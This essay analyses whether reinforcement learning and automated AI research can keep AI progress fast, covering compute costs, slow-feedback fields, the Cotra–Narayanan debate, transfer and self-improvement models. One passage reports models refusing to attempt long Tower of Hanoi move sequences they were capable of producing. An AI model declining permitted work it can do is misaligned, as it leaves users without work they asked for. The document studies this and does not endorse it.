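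The first of Goedecke's three answers in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* is that companies may be getting far more out of the same chips, often by fixing simple mistakes. He cites a second-hand story that the first GPT-4 training run used too little numerical precision when adding many small values. Khatri and colleagues' precision fix is better evidence that such details matter, although it made little difference to the same model once they had improved the rest of the training recipe.

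Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) doubts that avoiding botched training runs could save more than a factor of four in compute, which it equates with about half a year of progress. It also argues that a steady trend already includes many separate improvements, each of which looks dramatic to the people who make it. On this view, better training methods and tasks are part of that trend, and progress would have slowed without them.

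Goedecke's second answer is that people can't judge the speed of progress well once models are about as capable as the people judging them. That is a fair warning about relying on impressions, but METR and Epoch AI measure performance on set tasks, and their figures don't show the slowdown Patel expected either.

The third answer is that longer tasks depend on more than intelligence. Goedecke describes a test that required models to write out hundreds of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs. The models often refused to try, even though they could do any short part of the solution or write a program for all of it. A model that learns to persist can complete much longer tasks without learning anything else. Persistence is also a general habit, so a few thousand bits of feedback might be enough to teach it.

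Small gains in reliability have a similar effect. As in the earlier example of independent sub-problems, a model that gets each of n steps right with probability p completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. It has even odds of finishing when pⁿ = 0.5, so

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Reliability per step | Steps at even odds | Pass rate on a 693-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.09% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 3% |
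| 99.9% | 693 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 93% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long. The paper concludes that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because they show only the small gain in accuracy.

This also suggests that a model may not need rewards on long tasks to learn them. At 99% reliability per step, it would almost never earn a reward on a 693-step task, but it would pass half of its 69-step tasks. As with the easier star puzzles, training on those can raise its reliability until it passes half of its 138-step tasks, and so on.

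Patel's concern remains, but we can estimate its size. If a model passes a task half the time, cutting its error rate per step by a tenth raises the pass rate from 50% to about 54%, whether the task has 69 steps or 693. The improvement is equally easy to detect from the pass/fail verdicts at both lengths, so it should take about the same number of attempts to learn. But each attempt at the longer task uses ten times as much compute, so each doubling of task length takes twice as much compute as the one before.

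If task lengths double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and the compute for reinforcement learning has to grow eightfold too. Total training compute grows only about 3.5 times a year, which leaves a shortfall of a factor of about 2.3. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, the shortfall is a factor of about 5. Companies could cover some of it by giving reinforcement learning a larger share of training compute, until it takes up most of the total. The rest has to come from efficiency, including attempts that use less compute and the credit assignment methods described earlier, which extract more information from each verdict. Efficiency would have to improve quickly, but the required rates are not far-fetched compared with Epoch AI's estimate of falling costs.

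The starting cost was also low. Redwood Research guesses that one long attempt at a software task cost $0.10 to $1 in 2025, and that training might use 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. If attempts were ten times longer, the total would be $100 to $10,000. A company with a billion dollars to spend on training tasks could pay people $10,000 to build each of 100,000 tasks, so even then the compute for a task might cost no more than building it.

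The calculation assumes that the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a person would need, that mistakes come from general habits rather than an ever-longer list of separate weaknesses, and that every step is equally reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that accuracy actually falls as steps accumulate, partly because models make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before each answer reduced it. However, a model that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish much longer tasks than the formula predicts.

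The most doubtful assumption is that long tasks consist of the same kinds of steps as short ones. That may be roughly true of a large software repair, which involves many small edits and test runs. But a months-long research project also requires deciding which questions are worth pursuing, and a model gets little practice at that from tasks that end within an hour.

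## Judge how fast AI can improve where feedback is slow

Each round of Cursor's training on real users takes about five hours, so it could run about 1,750 rounds a year. Training that relies on week-long experiments could run 52 rounds a year, and training that relies on quarterly sales figures could run four. Zhu and colleagues' bug-fixing model needed 410 rounds to reach its best score. The table shows how long 410 rounds would take at each speed.

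| Time per round | Rounds a year | Time for 410 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 39 minutes (bug fixes scored by tests) | 13,500 | 11 days |
| 5 hours (Cursor's users) | 1,752 | 12 weeks |
| 1 week | 52 | 8 years |
| 3 months | 4 | just over 100 years |

A trainer with quarterly results would never take 410 small steps, so the last row is mainly a reason to change the method.

### When slow rounds cap progress

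More trials per round can partly make up for fewer rounds, but trials that run at the same time can't build on each other's results. A retailer that tests 10,000 changes at once gets up to 10,000 bits from one quarter's pass-or-fail results, about six times as many as Gernitis's model got from its whole training run.

Suppose a new product depends on six choices with ten options each, and each trial shows how many choices were right before the first wrong one. In each round of trials, a team can settle one choice, or it can test combinations of options and settle several choices at once.

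| Choices settled per round | Rounds | Trials in all | Time with quarterly results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60 | 18 months |
| 2 | 3 | 300 | 9 months |
| 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 6 months |
| 6 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 months |

Saving the first few months takes relatively few extra trials, but going from six months to three takes 500 times as many trials. Slow feedback therefore limits progress most when trials are expensive and each decision depends on the result of the previous one.

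A simulator shortens each round of trial and feedback, but it contains only what its builders know. Engineers can simulate a robot arm fairly well from the laws of motion. A simulated market relies on its builders' beliefs about customers, and a model could train on errors in those beliefs for three months before the next real sales figures showed they were wrong.

The other way to get around the delay is transfer, which means getting better at one task by training on another. If practice on tasks with quick feedback also makes a model better at marketing, the model will need fewer marketing results to learn from. Forecasts of AI progress in fields where feedback is slow differ mainly on how much transfer to expect.

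### The argument over a speed limit

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan about whether the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. Cotra was then working at the funder Open Philanthropy on how the world can prepare for extremely advanced AI.

Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, doing real tasks. Developers have to wait for failures the system can learn from, and people are reluctant to be test subjects while it still fails. His main example is self-driving cars. *Lab vs. Life* explains that each generation of driving software needed field trials to gather data for the next. It mentions Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, a situation few people would have thought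 to simulate. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan extends the point to AI in general, saying that models have finished learning from the internet and now need to learn by doing.

The comparison with cars is weaker for work in which mistakes do little harm. Narayanan treats the severity of errors as a separate factor and uses it to explain why AI tools that write research reports have been more useful than agents that shop for people. Cursor could collect feedback on hundreds of millions of code suggestions a day because a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of the programmer's time, whereas a bad lane change can kill someone. So the limit on how fast AI can improve should be strict in medicine or transport and loose in much office software, where wide use speeds up learning.

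Cotra's main reply is that transfer could greatly reduce the need for real-world data. She says AI companies seem to hope that, after ten million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. If law firms could supply 10,000 such examples a year, collecting enough would take one year instead of a thousand. Her numbers are only illustrative, but she thinks the companies could succeed.

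She also doubts that models have to work through failures in each job to become reliable. She thinks they mainly lack two general skills: noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. A model that reached human level at both might become reliable in many jobs at once.

Her third reply is that companies could put off most of the real-world learning. They might use AI mainly to speed up AI research, train it on simulations and their own internal work, and apply it to other jobs only once it was far more capable. Outsiders would then see little change for a while, and then a lot. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because much of the learning has to happen through use. He adds that AI companies have already had to put more effort into products than they wanted.

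In March 2026, Cotra, by then at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. This is evidence of fast progress in a field where tests give quick feedback, but it doesn't show that the progress will carry over to fields where feedback is slow.

In a later conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan accepts that AI could soon greatly improve its own speed and efficiency, because a program can measure both. He doesn't expect the same for creativity, which researchers hardly know how to test even in people. He also points to limits that no laboratory can remove, such as clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

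This last point is more about how fast AI changes the world than how fast AI itself improves. A system could become much better at designing drugs in a year, and patients would still have to wait for the trials. But the trials also provide feedback on the designs. If designing good drugs requires facts that can only be learned from patients, waiting for trials also slows the system's improvement.

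### Do skills carry over from checkable work?

Toby Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow gains. In his 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he recalls that DeepMind hoped its Atari-playing system would apply what it learned from one game to others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Similarly, a system that played Go better than any human couldn't play noughts and crosses.

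For every subject the trainers had in mind, pretraining text covered thousands of others, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. When a new model scored better on one subject, it had usually improved on many that nobody had tested. Reinforcement learning instead improves models on the subjects that companies choose to train on. Ord therefore expects new models to have fewer abilities that surprise their developers, and benchmark scores to be a weaker guide to performance on subjects they don't test.

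He bases this partly on how few bits each verdict carries, but the number of bits limits only how much a model can learn. How widely that learning applies depends on what the model learns. For example, the habit of checking a result before moving on takes few bits to strengthen and is useful in accounting, law and laboratory work, while a long list of chess openings takes far more bits and is useful only in chess. The Atari systems are also an imperfect guide because they started with no knowledge that two games could share, while a language model starts with a great deal.

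Results from small models are mixed on whether training on one task improves performance on another. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, training on maths with an answer key didn't improve the model's programming. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to search small star puzzles and could then solve many larger ones. A program could also check the new task in both cases, so neither result shows whether training on maths improves a model's essays or business plans.

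Nathan Lambert, who worked on the language model Tulu 3, gives an example of unplanned transfer in *State of play of AI progress* (2025). Training the model on a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved its maths and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find. If most transfer is like this, it will happen, but trainers won't be able to count on it in a particular field.

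Among the most capable models, progress on checkable work has been very fast. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The gap between easily checked work and other work is also large within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) estimates that models' time horizon is about 20 times longer on such tasks than on METR's. Redwood had expected a gap of only about four times. For a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, a factor of 20 would mean about 240 hours of skilled human work, or six full-time weeks. The horizon is shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies than on METR's.

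Ord's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but there are other explanations. When a task is easy to check, a model can test and fix its work as it goes, so it would do better on that task even if its training had been perfectly general. Companies also choose what to improve. Lambert points out that they treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new data that closely resembles them. So part of the lead in maths and code may come from where companies spent their money. Progress is also hard to measure in fields where work is hard to check, so some of it may go unnoticed.

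Narayanan's team at Princeton found a similar gap when they measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that is 70% accurate might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it can do, but could hardly use the second without supervision. The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, measuring how consistent the models were, how well they handled small changes, whether they detected their own failures, and how harmful those failures were. Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This suggests that the general skill at catching mistakes that Cotra described had not made models dependable by mid-2026.

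### When AI does AI research

Some AI research gets fast feedback and some gets slow feedback. A researcher can find out within minutes whether a program runs faster, and within hours whether a small model makes fewer errors. But a full-scale training run can take months, and it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. If AI systems could do all of this work well, they might speed up their own improvement, making today's trends a poor guide to future progress.

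Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models a case in which AI systems take over all AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research effort so far doubles. One more doubling of software then requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But the AI researchers are now twice as productive, so each doubling takes

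2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the next few look like this:

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | equally long | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates until something outside the formula stops it. At r = 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 81 days, so some physical limit would have to stop progress before then. Even at r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

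Forethought estimates from past progress in AI and other software that r is between 1 and 4. Computing power was growing quickly during that period, so Forethought lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. This lower range includes both acceleration and a gradual slowdown.

Forethought considers two bottlenecks, both forms of slow or scarce feedback. One is the computing power available for experiments. A million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could have far more ideas than they could test. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

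But a small experiment is an early proxy for a large one, and like any proxy it can mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. If many of the best ideas help mainly at large scale, researchers who test only small models will reject some of them. Cunningham and colleagues add that this pattern may exist only because researchers have been designing for ever larger models, and could change if hardware stopped growing.

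The other bottleneck is training time. If each new generation takes two months to train, developers can produce only six a year. Forethought suggests that they could use part of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to cut runs to a third of their length, and the remaining tenfold gain to train larger models. That would allow about 18 generations a year. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it. This conclusion depends on developers finding enough efficiency gains to keep shortening runs while also improving the models.

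### Lambert's doubts about automated research

Lambert expects AI to contribute to its own improvement but is less confident that the improvements will compound. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful. He attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of the last stages of training to gaining the final 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere, a task that no single score captures.

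He also expects diminishing returns from running many agents. Most researchers could use three or four at once and some could use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

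1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Narayanan estimates that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. If AI made coding instant, the whole job would be only 1.5 times faster. If AI made 90% of the work instant, the job would be 10 times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI learns to do the rest of the job, which in research includes choosing what to work on.

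Lambert's remaining objection is that a company with a limited supply of chips is unlikely to let automated researchers use billions of dollars' worth of computing without people deciding which projects to back.

A commenter on his 2025 post who thinks a rapid software explosion is likely made a fair reply. The commenter expects AI that is superb only at writing code to speed up research about threefold, and expects larger gains later from systems that beat people at the whole job, including the messy parts. If such systems exist, the messiness of research is no objection. But this argument depends on companies being able to train research judgement, and feedback on that judgement is slow. Unless it transfers from tasks with quicker feedback, models will have to learn it at closer to human speed.

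### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question than whether AI helps with AI research, which it plainly does. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or more chips. In their simplified model, it does if

(growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research effort) × u × 6.5 > 1

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first term is 1. The figure 6.5 is the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index when algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. The unknown, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

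For a rough estimate of u, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Reaching 15% would have required a total gain of more than ninefold.

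Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and small changes in its inputs can reverse the answer. They list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 9% to about 7%. But they also think staff overestimated the fourfold gain. If it was twofold, the gain per point was about 4%, below either threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

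The average over 16 points also would not show a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more now than it used to. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. So the calculation is modest evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining up to mid-2026, but it gives little reason for confidence about 2027.

The speed of improvement also depends on how long each development cycle takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether small improvements grow or fade from one cycle to the next, and finds that they can start to grow before anyone sees progress speed up. As a rough illustration, suppose the effect of an improvement grows by 10% per cycle. After a year, it would be about 1.5 times as large with quarterly cycles and 142 times as large with weekly ones. Research that gets quick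 feedback could therefore speed up sharply while research that depends on full-scale training barely changed.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar imbalance. If training splits its compute equally between two processes and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. That is a 1.8-fold gain, and further work on the same process cannot bring it above twofold. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could also improve the other process. They expect larger gains in work that is easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures. AI could also become much better at AI research and maths without improving as quickly at messier work.

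Money could extend the loop, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which software research is fully automated, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes unlimited within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. But Cotra and Narayanan disagree about whether it can spread that fast to work with slow feedback.

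### How much research Claude leads, and how good it is

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen over the past year at close to its earlier rate, so the jump in Claude's share hasn't yet visibly sped up progress across the industry. However, models released by September would reflect little of the research done in August.

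The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how good its decisions are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence that research judgement can improve within a year or so. But choosing the next step in a project is easier to score than choosing a project whose value won't be clear for years.

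Open-ended research is a harder test. In his July talk, Narayanan described an experiment that gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that researchers have covered in a finished but unreleased paper. The agents can't look up the answer, and the researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, can judge the result.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports two case studies of this kind. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A second run on one of the problems, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. We would expect good engineering but rejected research if skills transfer poorly from checkable to uncheckable work. However, two problems are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on one approach may judge another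 harshly. A fairer comparison would include papers by people new to the same problems, and the judges wouldn't know which papers were written by humans.

### Observations that would favour each view

More records in maths and programming would not settle the dispute, since everyone in it expects AI to keep improving there. These observations would be more informative:

| What to watch | Would favour fast progress in slow fields | Would favour a speed limit |
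|---|---|---|
| A practical skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as interviewing a client and drafting a legal complaint | It works on first release | It needs years of field data |
| Real-world examples needed for each new occupation | The number falls sharply with each generation of models | It stays about the same |
| Reliability of agents | It catches up with accuracy across many jobs at once | It improves one job at a time |
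| Open-ended research by AI agents | The original researchers start to accept the papers | Engineering improves but the papers still fail |
| Gain in research productivity per point on Epoch AI's index | It stays above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold | It levels off below it |

Narayanan accepts the first of these as a test of his view. He also told Cotra that he would change his mind substantially if AI companies began letting AI systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. The share of research that Claude reportedly does is a step in that direction, but only within the kind of work where AI is strongest.

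A developer could test transfer most directly by taking one base model and training copies of it with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, all on tasks that a program can check. Experts in unrelated fields would then compare the copies' work without knowing which was which. If they increasingly preferred the copies with more training, more for substance than for style, the training would be improving general abilities. If their preferences levelled off while the maths scores kept rising, Ord would probably be right that the gains are narrow. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial models because, as Cotra points out, they don't know what those models were trained on.
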